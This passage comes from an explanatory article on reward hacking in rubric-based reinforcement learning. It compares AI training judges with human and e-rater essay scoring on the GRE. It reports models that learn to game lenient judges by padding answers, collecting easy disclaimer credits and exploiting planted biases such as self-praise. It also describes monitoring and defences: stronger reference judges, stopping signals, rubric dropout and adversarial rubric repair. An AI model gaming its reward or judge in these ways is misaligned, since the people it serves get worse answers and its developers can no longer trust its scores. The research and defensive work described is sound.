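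Requiring all three reference judges to reject a criterion gives some protection. But each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, so their unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into categories. The examples below are invented.

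| Kind of mistake | Share | Example from the fever question |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the instruction to see a doctor and the reason for it. The answer gives only the instruction. |
| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning against giving medicine. The answer says only to go straight to hospital. |
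| The judge accepts a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion asks why fever is more dangerous before three months. The answer discusses fever in children generally. |

The training judges had instructions to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing, so an unclear prompt didn't cause the first kind of mistake. A human examiner in a hurry might well make all three kinds.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the proportions reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics. They might also reflect the rubrics themselves, since a collection with many two-part criteria will produce many half-met ones whichever model does the judging. The classification also has a weakness, because GPT-5.4 was one of the reference judges and its instructions presupposed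 that the training judge had been fooled. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier work more generally for recording such failures without identifying their causes.

*MetaRubric* (2026) explains why credit for missing content is especially harmful when the algorithm compares answers within a group. Suppose one answer says "take your baby to hospital now" and another says "seek appropriate care". If the judge gives both full credit for urgent referral, that criterion doesn't favour the first. If the vaguer answer also gains a point on another criterion, training will favour it. Over many questions, the model can learn to replace specific advice with general statements.

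### A signal for when to stop

Calling three frontier models for every criterion at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked in the trained model itself for a warning sign, which they call the self-internalization gap.

At each check, the model writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in front of it. The researchers then calculate how probable those same answers are when the model sees only the question. They average the logarithm of the probability over the answer's tokens. The gap is

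$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{question only}} - \ell_{\text{question and rubric}}$$

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the question alone and −0.5 with both the question and the rubric. The gap is −0.4, so a token is typically $e^{-0.4}$, or about 67%, as probable without the rubric as with it. If training narrows the gap to −0.2, this rises to 82%. If the gap closed completely, seeing the rubric would make no difference to how the model answers.

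This would be a poor signal if the answers written with the rubric got worse during training, since the gap could then close without any improvement in the answers written without it. The researchers checked the two runs with GPT-4o-mini, and the answers written with the rubric stayed good. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, about twice the best score that any later version in that run reached without it. The model could evidently do much of what the rubric required, but those requirements were hard to guess from the question.

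The gap correlated with the reference judges' scores at .91 to .97 in all four runs. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through training, but under GPT-OSS-120B it kept closing to the end. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the gap and the reference score both peaked at step 250, but a developer watching only the training judge's scores would have continued training to the end.

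Stopping training at the right time had a modest effect on the reference score. Across the three model sizes, the version with the highest training score was between 0.45 and 1.81 points out of 100 below the best version, while the version chosen by the gap was at most 0.13 points below it.

A more serious problem is that the gap measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble answers written for the rubric. If answers written for the rubric are worse, a shrinking gap suggests that the ordinary answers are getting worse too.

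### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues next had the three reference judges compare the untrained model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B, once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The paper's table of majority votes, which leaves out ties, covers 432 questions and gives shares of 86% and 82%. On 304 of those questions, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

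The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities of the answers from 1 to 7. Here are the average ratings for the test questions and for HealthBench.

| Quality | Test questions: untrained | Test questions: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
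| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the test questions, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and concision by 2.91. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. On HealthBench, the changes were smaller but mostly went the same way. The direct reversal, in which the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, occurred on only a third of the questions in the vote count.

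To explain the reversal, the researchers had a language model classify nearly 13,000 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise faults carried 8.6%. In HealthBench the split is 76.1% to 22.5%, which may be why the reversal was weaker there.

During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A sentence advising the reader to consult a doctor is easy to add to almost any medical answer. Specific factual statements are harder to get right, and the model's success rate on them rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%, even though they carried about half the weight.

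Criteria for faults are also harder to write than criteria for content, because a rubric writer can list four things a worried parent needs to know but can't list every false or distracting thing an answer might contain.

### What the judges without a rubric had to look for

The judges who didn't see the rubric still had instructions to rate the qualities in the table, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. The last instruction is sensible for medical advice, but it nearly describes how the trained and untrained answers differed.

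The scale for factual correctness also counts errors instead of measuring their share of the claims. One or two errors earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with ten claims gets a 5 and an answer with thirty gets a 3. Three false claims are worse than one for a parent who might act on any of them, but the lower rating doesn't show that the model's claims had become less accurate overall. When the researchers followed the same questions through training, answers that met more presence criteria contained more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims barely changed with the number of criteria met (a correlation of −.008).

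*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the judges' instructions can matter. One of its experimental rewards produced medical answers nearly three times as long as the untrained model's. These answers won 20.7% of comparisons against the untrained model's when the judges were given Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, and 88.6% when they were given instructions from another paper. Ryu and colleagues didn't report results for the standard rubric reward under the second set of instructions, so the reversal may depend more on the instructions' wording than the 78.4% suggests.

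The choice of judge matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges from different companies compare answers from trained and untrained models without seeing the rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of decided cases. In science, they disagreed about the same answers. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have favored the trained model's answers for being more complete, despite their extra length. In writing, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model, so rubric-based training doesn't make every kind of answer worse.

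The 78.4% in Mahmoud and colleagues' study reflects only language models' judgments, and the models may share preferences that doctors don't have. No doctors compared the answers. The expert labels covered individual criteria, not which answer was better overall, and they came from a different set of questions and answers.

The trained models' low scores on physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provide some independent support. The language model that applied those criteria agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (.62 against .65 on a scale similar to macro-F1). Asked about a baby with a fever, one trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not get lost in a long answer. This is better evidence than a general preference for shorter text, because physicians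 had decided what the answer needed to do.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once. Training involves chance, such as the order of the questions and the words the model happens to generate, so a second run could have produced somewhat different figures. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for this variation between runs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 66% preference for the untrained medical model had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across three runs. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, since the untrained model came out ahead overall in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs.

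Ryu and colleagues later trained the same model on the same kind of rubrics, with a newer training judge. In medicine, rubric coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers grew to nearly four times their original length, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. In comparisons made without the rubric, the trained model won only 3.1% of the time. Ryu and colleagues describe the standard reward as measuring recall (how much of the desired content an answer includes) but not precision (how much of the answer's content is worth having).

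### Are missing penalties the cause?

Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence about the rubrics is correlational. During training, answers to the same question became longer as they met more presence criteria, with a correlation of .53. Meeting more fault criteria had no such relationship with length. But they didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties, so they couldn't show that the missing penalties caused the decline.

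Others have since tried versions of that experiment. Ryu and colleagues had a language model raise the weights of the fault criteria. The trained medical model's win rate rose from 3.1% to 8.5%, but its precision didn't improve. When they instead added general criteria for including only what was necessary and for factual correctness, it won 4.3% of comparisons. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. The score on the physicians' criteria fell from 26.0 to 25.3.

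These failures count against the simplest version of the explanation, that the rubric only needs a little more weight on faults. They don't rule it out, because the weights may still have been too small. The medical rubrics average about 26 criteria, so two more of average weight would make up only about 7% of the total. A yes-or-no criterion also can't lower the score any further once an answer fails it. The untrained model in Ryu and colleagues' study already failed about 60% of the fault criteria, so adding more padding or more errors couldn't lower its score on those.

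The score on the physicians' criteria did rise, from 26.0 to 34.2, when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added a heavier criterion. This criterion covered whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking, and its weight was between a fifth and a half of all the original criteria combined. The researchers don't consider the comparison fair, because the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The gain does suggest that part of the damage came from something the rubric had left out.

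The missing penalties can't be the whole cause, though, since grouping the existing criteria also recovered part of the loss. Length alone doesn't explain it either. When the researchers halved the maximum length, the answers became 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. A model can still use a shorter answer to address mainly the easiest criteria.

### Rater error and an incomplete rubric

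The training judge's wrong credits resemble ordinary rater error. In science, GPT-4o-mini was clearly lenient, wrongly passing 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failing 4.4%. Only the differences between answers to the same question matter in this kind of training, so leniency does damage when it favours some answers over others. Leniency that added the same amount to every answer would do no harm here, though it could change who passes an examination.

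That kind of error also changes during training. An examination board can have a rater score anchor essays and assume that next week's essays will be much like them, but a model in training writes more and more of whatever the judge overrates. A judge's error rate on the untrained model's answers is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate 400 steps later. A developer would need to keep sampling new answers from the model and having reference judges or people score them.

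The missing penalties are a case of construct underrepresentation, like the lack of a criterion for truth in the library rubric. An omission may do little harm when the rubric scores answers from models that weren't trained on it. Once the rubric is used as a reward, training can raise a model's score by making its answers worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure.

A better judge reduces rater error and a more complete rubric reduces underrepresentation, but the two problems overlap in Mahmoud and colleagues' results. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, with the same rubrics, reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated without the rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. A judge that accepts vague or partial statements makes points easier to earn, and answers grew more under GPT-4o-mini, reaching 4.1 times their original length in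 medicine, compared with 2.8 times under GPT-OSS-120B. But even in science with the better judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

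## Second readers, planted biases and changing rubrics

When ETS added the e-rater program to GRE scoring in 2008, it chose a design in which fooling e-rater gained a candidate very little, so it didn't have to make the program impossible to fool. Wendler and Bridgeman call this design the check-score model.

1. A trained person scores the essay.
2. E-rater scores the same essay in the background.
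3. If the two scores are within half a point of each other, the human score stands.
4. If they are further apart, a second person scores the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.
5. If the two people differ by more than a point, ETS gets another human score.

If e-rater gives a BABEL essay a 5 but both readers give it a 1, the final score is 1, and the trick's only effect is that ETS needs an extra reading. The check also protects a brilliant essay that breaks the usual patterns. If a reader gives such an essay a 6 and e-rater gives it a 3, averaging would produce a 4.5, but under the check-score model the essay keeps its 6 if a second reader agrees with the first.

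### What the check costs and what it misses

*E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes a trial with 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. The standard was each person's score from human readers alone in one sitting. The table shows how often different ways of scoring the other sitting came close to that standard.

| Who scored each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
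|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person and e-rater combined | 77.7% | 94.2% |

The check triggered a reading by a second person only about 15% of the time, but it provided 2.6 of the 3.7 percentage points gained by always using two readers instead of one.

The saving looked smaller when ETS prepared the version it would use. With the half-point limit, ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score. For 100 essays of each type, that means 288 human readings instead of 400, or 28% fewer, not counting any third readings. For the 655,000 people who took the GRE in 2012, that would be over 700,000 fewer readings.

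ETS also tested the effect of a faulty e-rater. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the program to imitate one built from the essays of a weaker group. The need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed better with all-human scoring than before, presumably because more essays got a second human reader.

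The check can't catch a mistake that the person and the machine both make. Suppose a hurried reader gives a long, empty essay a 5 when it deserves a 3. E-rater tends to overvalue length, so it may also give the essay a 5, and then nobody looks again. If readers and e-rater each overrate 10% of essays, both will overrate the same 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if e-rater overrates half of the essays that readers overrate. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because ETS built e-rater to predict human scores.

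Combining the human and machine scores was the most accurate method in the 2005 trial, and Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for replacing the check with such a combination in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) confirms that essays still receive an e-rater score but doesn't explain how it affects the result. Inspira Advantage (2026), an admissions consultancy, states that ETS now averages the two scores when they closely agree, which fits the ETS web page that Perelman quoted in 2020. If ETS does average them, it has given up some protection against gaming in return for better accuracy on ordinary essays. The test has also had only one essay since September 2023, so a second essay no longer dilutes an inflated score.

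### A second reader for a training run

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the training judge scored about a million answers in one run, not far short of the 1.3 million GRE essays of 2012. If people had checked 15% of the answers, at two minutes each, it would have taken 5,000 hours. Training would also have had to wait for these checks, because the algorithm needs the scores from each step before it can adjust the model.

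Researchers therefore use a stronger AI judge as the second reader, but even that is too expensive to use on everything. In *Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards for training a model. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, scored that model's answers to a separate set of questions.

This reverses the roles in the GRE, where a human reader whom ETS trusts scores every essay and the cheaper e-rater checks the score. In training, the cheap judge scores every answer, and the expensive one looks at a sample without affecting the reward. An answer can therefore earn the full reward by fooling only the training judge, whereas an essay gains nothing by fooling only e-rater.

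The stronger judge can still show that something has gone wrong. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. If the stronger judge were merely stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout but would have kept rising too. The researchers concede that the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is not "ground truth", and that its errors might change as the trained model's writing changes.

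The two judges' scores would not have diverged if the judges had shared the same weaknesses. If both judges reward a confident tone, for example, both scores rise as the model learns to sound confident.

A developer could copy the GRE more closely by having two cheap judges score every answer and calling in an expensive one when they disagree. But the model being trained would then get its highest scores from answers that both cheap judges overrate. These might be only 1% of answers at the start, but training would reinforce them each time they appeared. GRE candidates get too little feedback to learn which essays both readers would overrate.

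### Planting a bias in the judge

When two judges' scores diverge, the developer still doesn't know which of the training judge's biases the model has found, or when it found it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, deals with this by planting a known bias. In its set-up, called CHERRL, one AI judge gives each answer an ordinary rubric score, the clean score. Another looks for a single irrelevant feature. The reward is

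$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with a clean score of 0.4 that also has the feature gets 0.9, which beats an honest answer with 0.8. The training algorithm receives only the total, while the researchers record both parts.

They planted four features, one at a time: certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following task and layout in the medical one. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the model to discover them within the training time.

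The researchers dated the start of the gaming to the first step at which the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers both passed set thresholds. The average bonus is half the share of answers with the feature, so the two measures are not independent evidence. The researchers tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The choice made little difference in most runs, but for the layout bias it moved the start anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

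The start varied from step 68 to step 478. The researchers expected a model to find a bias sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers, so they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain a favoured word, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means that the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

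The three features with ratios above 0.9 were in use by step 116, and the three with lower ratios took at least 300 steps. Self-praise during instruction following had the lowest ratio, 0.53, and started last. Six runs are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern makes sense. If good answers tend to be longer, a model learning to write good answers will also write longer ones, and it will soon receive any bonus the judge gives for length.

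The model also has to be able to produce the feature. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. The layout was also the only feature whose use didn't grow quickly once the model had discovered it.

A bias that takes a long time to appear can still do the most damage, as self-praise did. On HealthBench, the model trained with the self-praise bias scored 36.1, lower than with any other bias. The untrained model scored 42.8, and a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. Self-praise was also the most harmful bias in instruction following, where the model scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias.

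But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the same self-praising model scored 10.5 and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suggest that some of the models' learned habits happened to raise their scores with the benchmark's judge. If they are right, anyone using Arena-Hard as the second reader would have chosen the worse model. However, the difference is small and the explanation is a guess.

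Real judges are harder to study than ones with a planted bias, because their biases are probably smaller than a bonus of 0.5 and several may operate at once. The judge that supplies the clean score presumably has its own biases, which CHERRL counts as quality.

The researchers also built an AI agent to find when gaming starts. It reads a log that any developer would have, containing the step, question, answer and total reward, but not the clean score. The researchers know when gaming started, so they can check the agent's conclusions. An agent like this could help a developer decide when to look more closely, although finding four planted features wouldn't prove that it can find one nobody planted. The same doubt applied to the BABEL detector, which was trained on essays from a single generator.

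### Making the target less predictable

Memorised text works best when candidates know what kind of answer is expected. ETS responded by writing variants of its GRE questions. Two candidates may see the same argument, but one must examine its unstated assumptions and the other must say what questions would help to evaluate its recommendation. In a trial with 17,356 essays, e-rater's scores correlated with a human reader's at least as well overall as a second reader's did. This shows that e-rater can score the variants, but not that the variants work against memorised essays, because the writers were volunteers with little reason to use one.

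*Rubric Dropout* varies the rubric instead of the question. At each training step, it drops a random selection of the criteria, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that their rewards are comparable. Tests after training use the full rubric.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the developer hides half of them at each step. Answers A and B are the same, except that A opens with a tidy summary and so meets the criterion "well organised". With the full rubric, A always scores 0.1 higher than B. With half the criteria hidden, A scores 0.2 higher when that criterion is visible and ties when it is hidden, so its average lead is still 0.1.

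The training algorithm, however, divides the differences between answers by the spread of the rewards in the group. If A and B are the only answers in the group, A gets the same push from winning by 0.2 as from winning by 0.1, and no push from a tie. Hiding half the criteria therefore halves its average push. An answer C that meets four criteria B misses, and is otherwise the same as B, loses its advantage only when all four are hidden. This happens in 6 of the 252 possible selections, or about 2% of the time. So training still favours C almost as strongly as before, while the benefit of the tidy summary has halved. The researchers offer a similar intuition but don't claim to have proved that this is why the method works.

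They tested it with models of three sizes. These are the stronger judge's percentage scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

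Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. In medicine, hiding half the criteria did not help the smallest model.

Stopping training in time would have helped much more than hiding criteria. The science model trained on the full rubric scored 67.5% at its best, ten points above the average late in training for the model with half its criteria hidden. Taking the best of thirty measurements will overstate performance a little, but not by ten points. A developer who can pay for a stronger judge every 20 steps should probably use it to decide when to stop. Hiding criteria costs nothing extra and is more useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop.

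The method works less well when criteria in a rubric overlap. If two criteria both reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's scores further.

Randomly selecting criteria doesn't make the rubric a better measure of quality. If the rubric's author forgot to penalise false claims, every selection will omit that penalty too. It also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. In the medical runs with the largest model, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%. But unlike a filter for repeated paragraphs, this defence doesn't require knowing the trick in advance. It should weaken any shortcut whose reward comes from one or two criteria.

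### Adding the missing criteria

The most direct remedy is to write criteria that penalise gaming. RIFL, a training method published with the instruction-following benchmark AdvancedIF, adds a fixed set of criteria that penalise known faults. In CHERRL, a criterion against self-praise would have removed much of the benefit of self-praise, provided the judge applied it properly, but it would not have reduced the benefit of using favoured words. Such a criterion can also improve the measurement slightly, because a sentence about how excellent the advice is doesn't help a worried parent.

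A fixed list can't include tricks that nobody has seen yet. Online rubric revision, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds criteria during training, based on comparisons between answers. If a model starts telling parents that fever in a six-week-old usually comes from teething, comparing its answer with one that doesn't might lead to a criterion about false explanations. The new criterion would measure something important that the rubric had missed. But it can be added only after the model starts making the claim and whoever compares the answers notices that it is false.

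Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find such gaps before training begins. They object that earlier methods refine rubrics using whatever answers are available, instead of answers designed to exploit the rubrics. This objection seems weaker when the answers come from a model in training, since that model is already rewarded for exploiting the rubric. But finding a gap beforehand at least avoids having to train the model out of exploiting it later.

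Their method, RubricArmor, resembles the 2001 challenge to e-rater, with language models as both the writers and the readers. An attacker writes an answer meant to meet every criterion despite a serious defect. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer much worse. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are still in place. This continues for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row produce no accepted change.

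In one of their examples, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the fix is to add a factual check. Whether this improves the measurement depends on how broad the new criterion is. If it covers only the continent, an answer that gets the population wrong could still get full marks. Requiring every claim about Paris to be true would catch both errors, but is harder for a judge to apply.

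Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine collections of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. GPT-4.1-mini scored both answers with each rubric, and the rubric was counted as right if the better answer scored higher. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt were right 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When test answers were still written but no longer aimed at the rubric's weaknesses, RubricArmor's figure fell to 72.8%, so targeting those weaknesses seems to matter. In training, RubricArmor's rubrics produced the best results in 13 of 15 settings, across three models.

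The accuracy figures show that the rubrics became better at ranking ordinary answers, which a fix for one trick would not achieve. They don't show how well the rubrics work after hundreds of training steps, because the pairs didn't come from a model that had learned to exploit the rubrics. Each new criterion is also only one of many, so an answer that fails it can still make up the points on others.

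In the main experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite carried out the attacks, confirmed the defects, made the repairs and reviewed them. If it treats the false claim that teething causes high fevers as true, it won't exploit the claim as a defect or confirm it as one when it appears by chance. In the 2001 challenge, trained people read every essay, so they could recognise a weakness that e-rater had missed.

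The 2001 writers also tried to write good essays that e-rater would score too low, whereas RubricArmor looks only for bad answers that score too high. For the question about the feverish baby, a repair might add a criterion requiring an explanation of why fever is dangerous at that age, and an excellent two-sentence answer could fail it. The reviewer checks the criteria, but no step tests whether an excellent answer would still get full marks.
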